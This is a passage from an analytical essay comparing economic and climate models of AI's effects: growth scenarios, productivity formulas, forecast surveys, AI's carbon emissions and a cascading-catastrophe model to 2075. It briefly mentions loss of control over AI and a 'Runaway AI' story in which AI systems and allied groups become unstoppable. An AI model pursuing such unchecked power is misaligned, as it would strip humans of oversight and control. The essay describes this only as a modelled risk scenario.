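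The match with the substantial scenario means less than it might seem to, partly because the model used that scenario's values for everything the survey didn't ask about, including how many new tasks appear. The survey asked about time savings from "today's AI", but the model used the answers as the gain for 2030, which understates the expectations of anyone who thinks AI will improve. The list of tasks has the opposite effect. It implies that AI will be able to do 71% of cognitive work by 2030, but when the survey asked cognitive workers about their own working hours, the median answer was 27%, seemingly because people find it easier to imagine AI doing someone else's job. Using 27% would give 0.27 × 0.62 = 0.17, below the modest scenario's 0.20.

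### What the model leaves out

The model includes no policy responses, much like GO-Science's scenarios, and it does not predict how workers who lose their jobs would vote. It calculates incomes before any new tax, benefit or retraining scheme, so it overstates cognitive workers' losses if a government compensates them. If a government restricted AI, growth and layoffs would both be smaller. The economists note that transfers on the scale needed in the extreme scenario have no precedent, and that people who lost work to Chinese imports mostly went uncompensated.

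The model also omits business cycles, so when people lose their jobs, their reduced spending does not cause further job losses. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* cites the writer Martin Ford's argument that an economy built on mass markets must decline if automation takes away its customers' wages. Even a mild version of this effect would push unemployment above the model's figures, especially in the extreme scenario.

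*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that data centre construction and the rise in AI-related share prices have together increased demand enough to raise American GDP by about 0.6% and lower unemployment by 0.3 percentage points. The estimate excludes productivity gains, which are almost all that the Anthropic model includes. The modest scenario raises unemployment by only 0.1 points by 2030, so a boom of this size could hide the increase, and a crash could easily be mistaken for the start of a more severe scenario.

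The model also leaves out catastrophes, such as a major AI-enabled attack or a loss of control over AI, so every figure in the table applies only if none happens. This omission matters most for the extreme scenario, because Anthropic says that scenario would probably require AI that recursively improves itself.

The scenarios also leave out robots, which is one reason the projections stop at 2030. Capable robots would probably raise growth. They would also undermine the 33.6% pay rise for other workers, which comes from a shortage of people to do physical work.

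The scenarios leave out individual losses because everyone within a group earns the same. A programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, which in the extreme scenario is about 50% more than a programmer's. In the past, displaced workers who found new jobs typically lost 10–20% of their pay.

The omission that matters most for growth may be the feedback from research. As in GATE, AI helps research only by making the economy richer, and even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger. The economists call their estimate of this effect a likely lower bound. Readers who expect AI to speed up its own development have to adjust the inputs to reflect it. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model with stronger feedback, in which automating 13% of tasks in every sector is enough to cause explosive growth.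 The extreme scenario automates 27% of all tasks, but only cognitive ones.

In the scenarios, AI also doesn't improve machines at tasks they already did before 2024. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that improvements in machines have historically driven most productivity growth, so leaving this out probably also makes the scenarios' growth too low.

### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

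In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) say growth like that of the extreme scenario is extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years, although they expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively. They consider growth of 4–5% a year "a much more reasonable baseline", but say they are not making a forecast. Moll also commented on a draft of the Anthropic paper, which bases its treatment of capital partly on his work.

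They recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. An economy needs to grow by only 4.7% a year to double in 15 years. Growth in the substantial scenario averages about 4% a year from mid-2026 to 2030, so their baseline resembles that scenario continued for a decade or more. In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 40% in three and a half years.

Moll and Imas point out that even Anthropic's model reaches double digits only in its extreme scenario. This is weak support for their view, because the three scenarios only illustrate a range and have no probabilities.

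They mainly argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold at once, and they doubt that all five will. The model treats these assumptions quite differently.

| Assumption | In the extreme scenario |
|---|---|
| Automation is fast and economy-wide | Fast, but limited to cognitive work |
| People keep spending heavily on what AI automates | Partly: spending shifts towards other work |
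| Buyers want the output, and firms invest to produce it | Taken for granted |
| AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value | Taken for granted |
| AI automates research, and technology grows explosively | Left out of the equations, but probably needed to reach the inputs |

The model already reflects part of the point about spending. In the extreme scenario, AI cuts the cost of an automated task by 55%. Other things equal, people buy about 50% more of it, so they spend a third less on it. If demand responded even less, growth would be lower. Moll and Imas also mention "messy jobs" and goods that people value for the human contact, which are easy to overlook when modelling work as separate tasks.

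Their third assumption exposes a bigger gap. The extreme scenario requires a capital stock 56% larger than it would be without AI, and customers for a third more output, while nearly one in eight workers is unemployed. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) makes a related criticism: the scenarios and most other economic studies of AI estimate how much more people could produce, but few examine what the extra output would be for.

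The extreme scenario weakens the claim that all five assumptions must hold, because it produces a year of double-digit growth without automating physical work and with almost no speed-up in the growth of ideas. But it gets that growth by assuming that AI goes from 1.4% of all tasks to 30% in three and a half years, and that AI more than doubles productivity in each of those tasks. Moll and Imas can accept every equation and still reject those inputs. Their case looks strongest on how fast AI will be adopted, since adoption has mostly been slow historically, and weaker on what AI will be able to do.

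Moll has bet $40,000 on this view. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and a partner gain $60,000 unless American GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033, in which case they lose $240,000. The bet is therefore worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of such growth below 20%. They would narrowly lose in the extreme scenario. Its growth rate of 15.4% is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to ordinary growth of 16.6%, or about 16% per person.

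## One productivity formula with two different answers

Two papers from 2024 put different inputs into the same model of AI's effect on productivity, so comparing them is the reverse of a climate model intercomparison, which gives different models the same inputs. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI would raise productivity by 0.66% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, estimated 6.8%, about ten times as much. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists both sets of inputs side by side and lets readers try their own.

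### Four factors

Both papers calculate the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) by multiplying four factors, much as Anthropic's model does:

$$\Delta\text{TFP} = e \times p \times s \times \ell.$$

Here $e$ is the share of GDP that comes from tasks exposed to AI, meaning tasks that AI could take over or help with, and $p$ is the share of those tasks for which AI is worth its cost. The variable $s$ is the fraction of labour cost that AI saves, and $\ell$ is labour's share of income, adjusted for the kinds of work AI affects. The formula includes $\ell$ because AI saves wages but not the cost of buildings and machines.

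The formula follows from Hulten's theorem, which holds for small changes. For example, if tasks worth 1% of GDP become 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.1%. Acemoglu estimates that AI makes 4.6% of the economy 14% cheaper, while the higher estimate is that it makes 30% of the economy 23% cheaper.

The last two columns of the table show what happens to each estimate if one input changes to the other paper's figure.

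| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's result after the swap | The higher result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Share worth doing with AI | 23% | 50% | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| **Gain over ten years, no swap** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | – | – |

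The exposed share accounts for 47% of the gap, the share worth doing with AI for 33%, the labour savings for 17% and labour's share of income for 3%. The gap is measured in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

None of these disagreements is close to tenfold. Changing Acemoglu's inputs one at a time adds 1.3, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.04 percentage points, or about 2.5 in total, but changing all four together adds 6.2. The other 3.7 points arise because the higher inputs multiply one another.

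### Where the inputs came from

Acemoglu's 20% matches a study that rated individual tasks by whether a language model could greatly shorten them. Aghion and Bunel took 60% from a study that rated the abilities each job requires. That study measured a share of tasks rather than of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume the two are similar.

Even the same ratings can give very different figures. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses a later version of the task ratings, but counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, which gives 42% of jobs. The largest disagreement between the two papers is therefore partly about what to count, and better evidence about AI would not settle that part.

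Both papers base the share of exposed tasks worth doing with AI on a study of computer vision, which found that AI was worth its cost for 23% of vision tasks at American firms. Acemoglu kept this figure for the whole decade, which assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would fall by 22% a year, to about 8% of their starting level after ten years. This raised the share to about 50%. If costs fell by 50% a year, it would be about 80%. Holding costs constant seems the least defensible of Acemoglu's choices, though raising the share to 50% only doubles his estimate.

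The figures for labour savings are averages of a few experiments. Acemoglu averaged a 14% gain among customer service workers and a 40% gain among analysts to get 27%. But the customer service workers' gain rose to about 25% after a few months, which raises the average to 32.5% if that figure is used instead. Aghion and Bunel also included a 55.8% gain among programmers, which raises the average to 40%. Acemoglu had left that study out because it tested too narrow a task.

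Treating a gain in output per hour as an equal cost saving also overstates the savings. A worker who gets 25% more done in an hour costs only 20% less per task.

Aghion and Bunel give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year, which includes Acemoglu's result. They call their figure of 0.68 points a "median estimate", but it is the product of one chosen set of inputs, with labour savings at the top of their range and an exposed share near the top of its range. Using the midpoint of every range would give about 0.43 points a year, or 4.3% over the decade.

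### What later evidence shows

Both estimates date from 2024 and hold the exposed share fixed for ten years, although AI systems have since become far more capable. How much firms gain from them is less clear. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) reports that several studies of individual firms or workers find meaningful productivity gains, while a few find none, and that the effect on economy-wide productivity has been fairly small. Experiments on a few suitable tasks may therefore overstate the average saving.

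Korinek and colleagues' figures for mid-2026 imply that people used AI for about 1.4% of all tasks in the American economy. That share would have to roughly triple by 2034 to match Acemoglu's inputs, and grow about twentyfold to match the higher inputs. The figures don't rule out either estimate, because the definitions differ somewhat and we can't tell from one early measurement how fast use will spread.

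The Forecasting Research Institute reports that Penn Wharton estimates a gain of 1.5% by 2035. This is closer to Acemoglu's result, but it is not independent support for his equation because the estimate follows his framework.

### How climate scientists divide the spread

Climate projections differ for three main reasons: people may emit more or less, models respond differently to the same emissions, and the climate varies naturally from year to year. Hawkins (2009), in *The potential to narrow uncertainty in regional climate predictions*, written with Rowan Sutton, separated these sources. Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, used newer simulations to do this more accurately. Their basic equation is

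$$T = S + M + I,$$

where $T$ is the total variance (a measure of spread), $S$ is the part due to the choice of emissions scenario, $M$ is the part due to differences between models, and $I$ is the part due to natural variability.

To measure natural variability, modellers run one model many times with the same emissions but slightly different starting conditions. The runs diverge because weather is chaotic. Lehner and colleagues used seven models with 16 to 100 runs each. Averaging a model's runs removes most of the chance variation, so the differences between the seven averages show how much the models differ. To measure scenario uncertainty, they averaged 28 models under each emissions scenario and compared those averages.

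For global temperature, natural variability is the largest source of uncertainty in projections at first. Differences between models then dominate for much of the first half of the century, and the choice of scenario takes over by about mid-century. Research funders can use this breakdown to judge whether better models would help, since these could narrow $M$ but not the uncertainty about how much people will choose to emit.

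The result also depends on which scenarios people include. Removing an extreme scenario shrinks $S$ even if nobody has learned anything about the climate. And $M$ mixes structural with parameter uncertainty, because CMIP, the main climate model intercomparison, lacks sets of runs that vary the parameter settings widely within each of several models.

### Applying the split to AI

For AI, a capability pathway corresponds to an emissions scenario, and a model of how those capabilities affect the economy corresponds to a climate model. Recessions and booms would correspond to natural variability, but the productivity formula leaves them out.

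The two 2024 papers use the same formula, so $M$ contains no structural uncertainty. Their results differ only because their inputs differ, and some of those inputs, such as the future cost of computing, really belong to the scenario. If both papers had used the same share of tasks worth doing with AI, their results would have differed by less than fivefold instead of tenfold.

Hulten's theorem applies to small changes, and making 30% of the economy 23% cheaper isn't small, but the approximation makes little difference here. An exact calculation gives 7.3% if people need all tasks in fixed proportions, or 8.1% if they always spend the same share of income on the tasks AI affects.

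The formula omits two effects that could matter far more, and no choice of its four inputs can represent them properly. Aghion and Bunel note that AI may also help people find new ideas, which could keep growth higher permanently. Otherwise, the extra growth stops once the economy has finished adopting AI. They also warn that a few large companies control much of the data and computing power, which could hold growth back.

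Models with other equations give very different results for similar amounts of automation. In the higher estimate, AI affects 30% of the economy and raises productivity by 6.8% in a decade. At about that level of automation, Anthropic's extreme scenario and GATE produce far faster growth. The models also assume different savings per task, so their equations account for only part of these differences. Potlogea and Ho themselves think existing models, including GATE, are probably misspecified.

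The outputs also measure different things. As an alternative to the formula, Aghion and Bunel compare AI with earlier technologies. Productivity growth in Europe was 1.3 points higher in the electricity boom of the 1920s than before the First World War, and American growth rose by 0.8 points in the computer boom that began in the 1990s. These figures are for output per unit of labour, while the 0.68 figure is for TFP. In a standard growth model, a TFP gain of 0.68 points raises labour productivity by about 1.1 to 1.2 points once investment has adjusted, which is within the historical range.

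Another approach projects AI's contribution from investment in software, research and data. MS2Discovery, a research institute at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, published an abstract for a talk on this by the economist Jonathan Haskel. The abstract's central estimate is that AI would add up to 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. Comparing that 1 point directly with a TFP estimate would exaggerate the disagreement.

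### Economists given the same AI

The survey by Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute is closer to an intercomparison, but it compares people's forecasts instead of models' results. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public to forecast the American economy under the same three AI scenarios.

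The scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030. In the slow one, it can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all five-day jobs, and in the rapid one, it surpasses freelance software engineers altogether. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The researchers told participants that regulation or other obstacles might still delay the use of AI.

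The median economist expected GDP to grow by 2.0% a year in the late 2020s with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. The table compares the groups' overall forecasts with those for the rapid scenario.

| Group | GDP growth to 2030, overall | GDP growth to 2030, rapid AI | TFP growth to 2030, overall | TFP growth to 2030, rapid AI | GDP growth in the late 2040s, rapid AI |
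|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 5.3% |
| Accurate forecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.5% |

TFP had recently been growing by 0.97% a year. The economists' overall forecast is about 0.2 points higher, an increase that falls between the two 2024 estimates of AI's effect. Their forecast for rapid AI is about 1 point higher than the recent rate, an increase larger than either estimate. The comparison is rough because the survey forecasts include everything that affects productivity.

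The researchers also split the variance in the economists' forecasts of GDP growth to 2030. Differences between the AI scenarios accounted for only 5% of it, disagreement among economists about growth within a scenario for 16%, and each economist's own uncertainty for 79%. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement within a scenario accounted for a larger share, 40%.

The scenario share is small partly because the economists gave rapid AI an average probability of only 14%. Lehner and colleagues in effect weight their scenarios equally, but a rough calculation from the survey's published figures suggests that equal weights would raise the share only to about 10%.

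The survey also has a weakness that a tighter protocol could fix. Each scenario combines office work, research and robotics, so two economists could accept "rapid" progress while imagining quite different machines. Some of their apparent disagreement about economics may therefore be about AI. The researchers think this effect is small, because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. They also think the historical data shown beside the questions may have anchored the forecasts. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey.

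### What an AI intercomparison would need

A proper intercomparison would start with several capability pathways, each giving yearly figures for which tasks AI can do, at what cost and how reliably. The organisers would have to convert these figures into shares of the economy once, for all participants, to avoid repeating the confusion between 20%, 42% and 60%. Ordinary AI tests are a poor basis for this. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* proposes tests closer to real work, which predict AI's performance in different occupations better than general tests do.

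Some models, like GATE, can't accept such a pathway as built because they calculate AI's abilities themselves. Their teams could run them twice, once with the shared pathway and once with their own calculation. The difference between the runs would show how much of each model's result comes from its assumptions about AI progress and how much from its economics.

Every team would also report the same outputs for the same country and years, including GDP, TFP, labour productivity, wages, employment and workers' share of income. They would publish their code so that outsiders could find errors like the one in the AI 2027 model. If each team also ran its model with agreed low, middle and high inputs, researchers could separate parameter uncertainty from structural uncertainty better than CMIP can.

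The teams should be independent of AI developers, which have a financial interest in the results, and should use different models. Three teams using Acemoglu's formula would provide little evidence about whether the formula is right. The organisers could therefore group related models and give each group equal weight, however many teams use it.

The MIT Stone Center has already added Korinek and colleagues' inputs to its comparison, though it had to convert their six-year totals into yearly rates and explain differences in definitions. Sarma and colleagues want models of how AI spreads to include regulation, organisational change and limits on infrastructure. They suggest that the AI Workforce Research Hub, part of the US government's AI Action Plan, could support this work, since its task already includes regular analyses of different levels of AI impact. A government body could set common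 deadlines and inputs, but it would need to let teams publish results that contradict official policy.

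## Estimating AI's effect on carbon emissions with climate models

Researchers have used existing climate models to trace at least one effect of AI from cause to consequence. AI changes carbon dioxide emissions directly, through the electricity that data centres use, and indirectly, through what people do with AI. Two studies from 2026 put these changes into integrated assessment models. *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* finds that AI could raise the world's cumulative emissions up to 2040 by as much as 11% or lower them by as much as 1.4%. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) estimate that AI would add 0.1°C to 0.8°C of warming by 2100 if climate policy stayed weak.

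### A gap in the climate scenarios

Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways* that the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) behind most climate scenarios take too little account of AI. They expect AI to affect every driver in the pathways and warn that it could quickly make today's scenarios obsolete. IIASA, the Austrian institute that hosts the pathways' data, acknowledges that the narratives do not explicitly include digitalisation.

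In *How will artificial intelligence influence climate science?*, Rylander (2024) reports that Carlsen sees three ways forward. Researchers could give up on long-term scenarios because the uncertainty is too great, use AI to help write them, or build a database of factors to combine as each study requires. The last approach would work much like the morphological analysis behind the GO-Science and CFG scenarios.

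Carlsen and a co-author have since helped fill part of the gap. *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, which they wrote with Fan, Wilson and colleagues, uses records from 62 countries to project how far people will adopt digital technology in each pathway. *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways*, by Fan, Wilson and colleagues, then projects that data centres will use between 1,800 and 5,000 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity a year by 2050. The range is based on two past periods. From 2010 to 2017, better equipment almost cancelled out the growth in demand for computing, and from 2020 to 2024 it did not. Uncertainty about growth and efficiency within the sector affected the projections more than the choice of pathway did. A researcher who runs all five SSPs will therefore still miss most of the range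 for data centres, which supports Carlsen's complaint.

The pathways' income figures are a smaller problem if AI's effects are modest. In Ye and colleagues' milder case, income per person grows at a rate within the range of the five existing pathways. Only their more dramatic case has faster growth than all five.

### From electricity to tonnes

Direct emissions are the easiest part to estimate, because they equal the electricity used multiplied by the emissions per unit of electricity. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres and identified those that appear to be built for AI. They estimate that these used 57.2 TWh in 2024 and, at an average of 357 grams of greenhouse gases per kilowatt-hour, caused 20.4 million tonnes of emissions.

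The 2030 estimate combines documented construction plans, which imply about 250 TWh of electricity use, with projections of each country's grid carbon intensity from three integrated assessment models. Projected emissions are 68.7 million tonnes under current climate policies, or 48.3 million if grids are on course for net zero by 2050. Cleaner grids would help less in the United States, where on-site generators, mostly gas-fired, are due to supply a fifth of the electricity for AI data centres.

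Researchers can check each of these steps against power ratings, planning documents or grid records. The result is in tonnes, which existing climate models can use directly. AI's effect on trust in elections has no comparable unit or ready-made model.

Even so, the physical figures are uncertain. The British government recently acknowledged that data centre emissions could be 100 times its earlier estimate (Bambridge, 2026, *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast 100-fold*). Estimates also vary with which emissions are counted. Ye and colleagues start their model with 220 million tonnes from AI in 2020, more than ten times what Xie and colleagues find for 2024. The larger figure covers all data centres and includes the emissions from making their equipment, while Xie and colleagues count only emissions from the electricity used by AI facilities.

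### From interviews to model inputs

*Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* draws on expert judgement because nobody can measure how much AI will cut the cost of solar power by 2040. Seventeen people from universities, research organisations and technology companies took part, according to the study's supplement. Fifteen gave interviews about how AI might affect efforts to cut emissions, when each effect would matter and how important it would be, and the best and worst outcomes they could imagine for 2050. Twelve took part in workshops and surveys.

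The researchers used the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the resulting estimates as low, medium and high inputs. The table shows some of these inputs for 2040.

| Effect of AI by 2040 | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's electricity use, as a share of all electricity used in 2024 | 3.2% | 10.4% | 26.9% |
| Cost of renewable energy | −1.7% | −16.3% | −40.2% |
| Efficiency of fossil fuel extraction | +5.2% | +11.0% | +55.3% |
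| Cost of passenger transport | −7.1% | −27.1% | −52.1% |
| Demand for passenger transport | −16.3% | +21.8% | +80.7% |
| Demand for material goods | −16.1% | +27.5% | +86.5% |

These numbers went into TIAM, an integrated assessment model that divides the world into 15 regions. The researchers combined them into four scenarios that differ in how fast AI grows and in what governments do about AI and the climate.

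In AI Race, every effect is large, so AI uses a lot of electricity but also makes clean energy much cheaper. In AI Flop, nearly every effect is small. In the climate-misaligned scenario, AI uses as much electricity as in AI Race, gets 45% of it directly from fossil fuels, encourages people to travel more and does little for clean energy. In the climate-aligned scenario, AI uses little electricity, all of it from dedicated renewable sources, and makes clean technology much cheaper.

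This method makes the experts' guesses explicit, so other teams could use them in their own models and outsiders can check them. The electricity figures look too high. The median for 2030 is 1,395 TWh for AI alone. That is more than the roughly 1,250 TWh that the International Energy Agency projects for all data centres in its highest scenario, which Fan and colleagues cite. Using 1,395 TWh in a year would require an average of 159 gigawatts, while Xie and colleagues found existing and planned facilities totalling 48.5 gigawatts by 2030. Their inventory surely misses some facilities, and companies will announce more, but probably not enough to triple the total in four years. For 2040, the experts' high figure of 8,311 TWh is well above the most that Fan and colleagues project for all data centres in 2050.

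The upper end of the result, 11% more emissions, may therefore be too high. But the four scenarios appear not to use the estimates for material goods, although demand for these could rise by 87%.

### DICE with an AI sector

Ye and colleagues instead extended the 2023 edition of the climate-economy model DICE. The planner in their version, DICE-AI, can also invest in AI, which then affects the climate in four ways. It makes the economy grow, uses energy itself, helps people emit less and helps them adapt to warming. Emissions, before any cuts that people pay for, are

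$$E = (1-\Omega)\,(\sigma K + \sigma_A K_A),$$

where $K$ is ordinary capital, $K_A$ is AI capital, $\sigma$ and $\sigma_A$ are the emissions per dollar of each, and $\Omega$ is the share of emissions that AI saves.

The model has two cases. In one, AI resembles earlier information technology, and income per person grows by about 2.1% a year in the second half of the century. In the other, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% by 2100. Without AI's extra contribution, growth would slow to 1.8%. The table shows annual emissions in 2100 with a low carbon price. The savings are the amount left over when the other figures are added up.

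| Billion tonnes of CO₂ in 2100 | Like information technology | Like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Original DICE | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Added by economic growth | +12.8 | +21.2 |
| Added by computing | +9.9 | +40.4 |
| Saved with AI's help | −8.3 | −12.3 |
| **Total** | **76.2** | **111.1** |
| **Warming in 2100 (3.4°C in original DICE)** | **3.5°C** | **4.2°C** |

The savings are about 10% of emissions in both cases, which is the model's upper limit. Ye and colleagues found no direct estimate, so they chose this limit after reviewing other studies. They calculate that AI would have to reduce the carbon intensity of the economy by about 28% in the milder case and 90% in the other to cancel out the emissions it causes.

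The computing figure for the industrial revolution case is hard to believe. AI alone would emit 40.4 billion tonnes, more than the whole world does in 2100 in climate scientists' Medium scenario. The figure depends heavily on $\sigma_A$, the carbon emitted per dollar of AI capital. Ye and colleagues set it by dividing the 220 million tonnes from data centres in 2020 by an AI capital stock of $0.95 trillion. Those emissions come from all data centres, while the capital stock includes only investment in AI. Even in more recent years, AI has accounted for less than a quarter of the electricity used by American data centres, according to Fan and colleagues. The model therefore probably starts with too high a value of $\sigma_A$.

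The main conclusion holds despite this. If computing caused no emissions and AI still cut the rest by 10%, emissions in 2100 would be about 67 billion tonnes in the milder case and 75 billion in the other, both higher than without AI's extra growth.

The weak climate policy matters more. The original DICE run is already slightly warmer in 2100 than the median for climate scientists' High scenario. In a cleaner economy, the same extra growth would cause fewer emissions. When Ye and colleagues limit warming to 2°C, the planner in the industrial revolution case also invests 12.7% of output in AI in 2100 instead of 5.1%, because climate damage no longer reduces the returns.

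They also compare AI's economic benefits with the climate damage it causes. With weak policy, the damage cancels out 21% of the benefits in the milder case and 27% in the other. With the model's ideal carbon tax, these shares fall to 4% and 1%.

The percentages depend heavily on the damage function. Two alternative functions from a review of damage studies change the 21% to 5% and 106%, and at 106% AI leaves people worse off overall. More precise data on AI's electricity use would do little to narrow this range, because the range comes from a long-running dispute among climate economists about the cost of warming.

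### Why the results differ

The two studies' results are more compatible than they look. If people emit about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year until 2040, an 11% increase would add roughly 70 billion tonnes in total. At 0.48°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, the rate implied by the newest climate scenarios, that is about 0.03°C of extra warming. DICE-AI gives larger figures mainly because it runs to 2100, which leaves time for extra growth to accumulate. In its milder case, AI raises income per person by about 4% by mid-century and 14% by 2100.

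The studies also include different effects. The experts' estimates don't include a figure for economic growth, although demand for goods and travel may reflect some of it. DICE-AI includes growth but has no separate energy sector, so it can't show what happens if AI makes solar panels or oil drilling cheaper. Its savings also depend on how much AI there is, regardless of what people use it for. The expert-led study allows for governments and companies directing AI towards climate goals, which helps explain how it can find a small fall in emissions.

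Wilson, Krey and colleagues explain in *Digitalisation impacts on energy transitions and climate targets* that researchers have yet to reconcile detailed energy models with macroeconomic ones. Their energy model starts from a single SSP and varies how people use digital technology. In the model, the world needs roughly twice as much electricity in 2050 with the most harmful uses as with the most helpful ones. Transport makes the largest difference to emissions, because ride-hailing apps can either draw people away from buses or help them share cars. They conclude that such indirect effects matter much more than data centres' energy use.

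MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) describes results from a third climate model, the public simulator En-ROADS, that also point to indirect effects. AI's own emissions add about 0.1°C by 2100, and even a fourfold cut in the energy AI needs would make hardly any difference. But if AI eventually makes the world economy 25% larger, warming in 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C. In DICE-AI's industrial revolution case, however, computing adds nearly twice as much carbon dioxide as economic growth. En-ROADS seems more believable on this point, given the problem with DICE-AI's starting figure.

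### What experts still have to judge

Climate models can estimate the emissions and warming from a larger economy, but researchers must first assume how much AI will enlarge it. For the productivity gains in their milder case, Ye and colleagues used half of Acemoglu's lower estimate (0.53% over ten years). They based the other case on past industrial revolutions, which raised growth by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5.

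These cases are presented as a lower and an upper bound, but economists who study AI consider much faster growth. Growth in the industrial revolution case reaches 4.1% a year only in 2100, while in Anthropic's substantial scenario the American economy grows by 5.4% in 2029. With growth that fast, emissions might rise much sooner, or AI might make clean energy cheap much sooner. DICE-AI cannot show which effect would be larger, because its ceiling on savings stays at 10% however capable AI becomes.

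Estimates of how much AI could help with adaptation also depend on judgment. Ye and colleagues assume that unlimited AI could halve the damage to agriculture, health and several other sectors but do nothing for tourism or wetlands. At 3°C of warming, this would reduce the loss from 3.1% of output to 1.8%. They assume AI achieves half of that reduction by 2050, and acknowledge that there is no empirical evidence yet for how much AI can help.

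To show the uncertainty, Ye and colleagues ran the model 2,000 times with different values for adaptation, AI's savings and how fast computing becomes cleaner. Their ranges for emissions and warming cover only those three inputs and leave out uncertainty about economic growth, which they consider deeper.

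## A model of combined catastrophes to 2075

The studies of AI and carbon emissions trace one effect along a path that climate scientists had already modelled. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, by Undheim and Ahmad (2024) of Stanford University, is much broader. They tried to estimate how many large disasters would have to strike close together to put the world on a path towards human extinction. Their model runs to 2075 and covers AI, climate change, war and synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms.

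### From five stories to 19 curves

The modellers began with five stories. In Growth and Collapse, fusion power drives decades of growth that end in an energy disaster. In Climate Cataclysm, a drought destroys half of the world's food production. In SynBio in the Wild, two laboratory leaks ruin drinking water and ecosystems. World War III ends in nuclear winter. In Runaway AI, powerful groups ally with AI systems until nobody can stop them, and by 2070 a class of human–machine hybrids governs.

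To turn the stories into numbers, Undheim and Ahmad picked one or two key events from each and looked for published statistics that those events would affect. They had hoped to use 64 indicators but found too little data, so they settled on 19. Corruption, revolutions and the automation of work were among those they dropped. The 19 include world GDP, trade, patents, military spending, armed conflicts, migration, carbon dioxide and adult obesity. The closest to AI are the number of transistors on a chip and the number of industrial robots, but no indicator measures what AI can do or how much people use it.

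The model extends each indicator's past trend to 2075, and a disaster changes the indicator's growth rate by 50% for a "high" impact, 30% for a "medium" one and 0–10% for a "low" one. World GDP has grown by about 3.5% a year, so a high negative impact halves its growth to 1.75%. A single disaster therefore usually slows the economy without shrinking it, though in World War III GDP drops to 80% below its 2025 level. The model uses the Great Depression as a guide to timing, so the effects last about a decade and are worst in the first five to seven years. The indicators are rescaled and combined into one index for each area, such as the economy or governance.

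This conversion leaves out much of each story. In Runaway AI, GDP grows faster from 2050 onwards even though people lose control of their institutions, so it is a poor measure of the harm in that story. In SynBio in the Wild, GDP stays at or above its normal path. Undheim and Ahmad acknowledge that a story of extinction can look neutral or even positive in purely economic terms.

Next they combined the stories. One combination joins AI with synthetic biology, another joins AI with climate change, and a third joins Growth and Collapse with Climate Cataclysm and a crisis of governance. A "monster" scenario includes all five stories. For these combinations they changed the rules so that growth turned negative instead of slowing, with minimal rebound before 2075. In the monster scenario they also multiplied the damage by 1.1 to 1.3.

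### How many disasters it takes

In the model, the world recovers from a single disaster within 25 years. Several disasters in quick succession around 2050 can cause a long depression with no visible recovery within 25 years. With a modest interaction effect, three to five disasters at about the same time produce what Undheim and Ahmad call "a path towards humanity's extinction based on economic decline alone".

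That last phrase goes further than the model can support, because the model has no equation for deaths and even the monster scenario stops short of extinction. *Scenarios 2075* (Undheim, 2023) reports that 145 experts in a companion survey did not consider 2075 a relevant time frame for human extinction, though they were strongly concerned about 2225 and beyond.

The number of disasters needed for severe results depends on the interaction term, the part of a model that represents how much the combined effect of two events differs from the sum of their separate effects. When Undheim and Ahmad added only the separate damage from each disaster, severe results appeared only with five to seven disasters. With an interaction term, three to five were enough, and in their conclusion they put the number at "two or more". They call their approach conservative, but they cite no data used to estimate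 the term.

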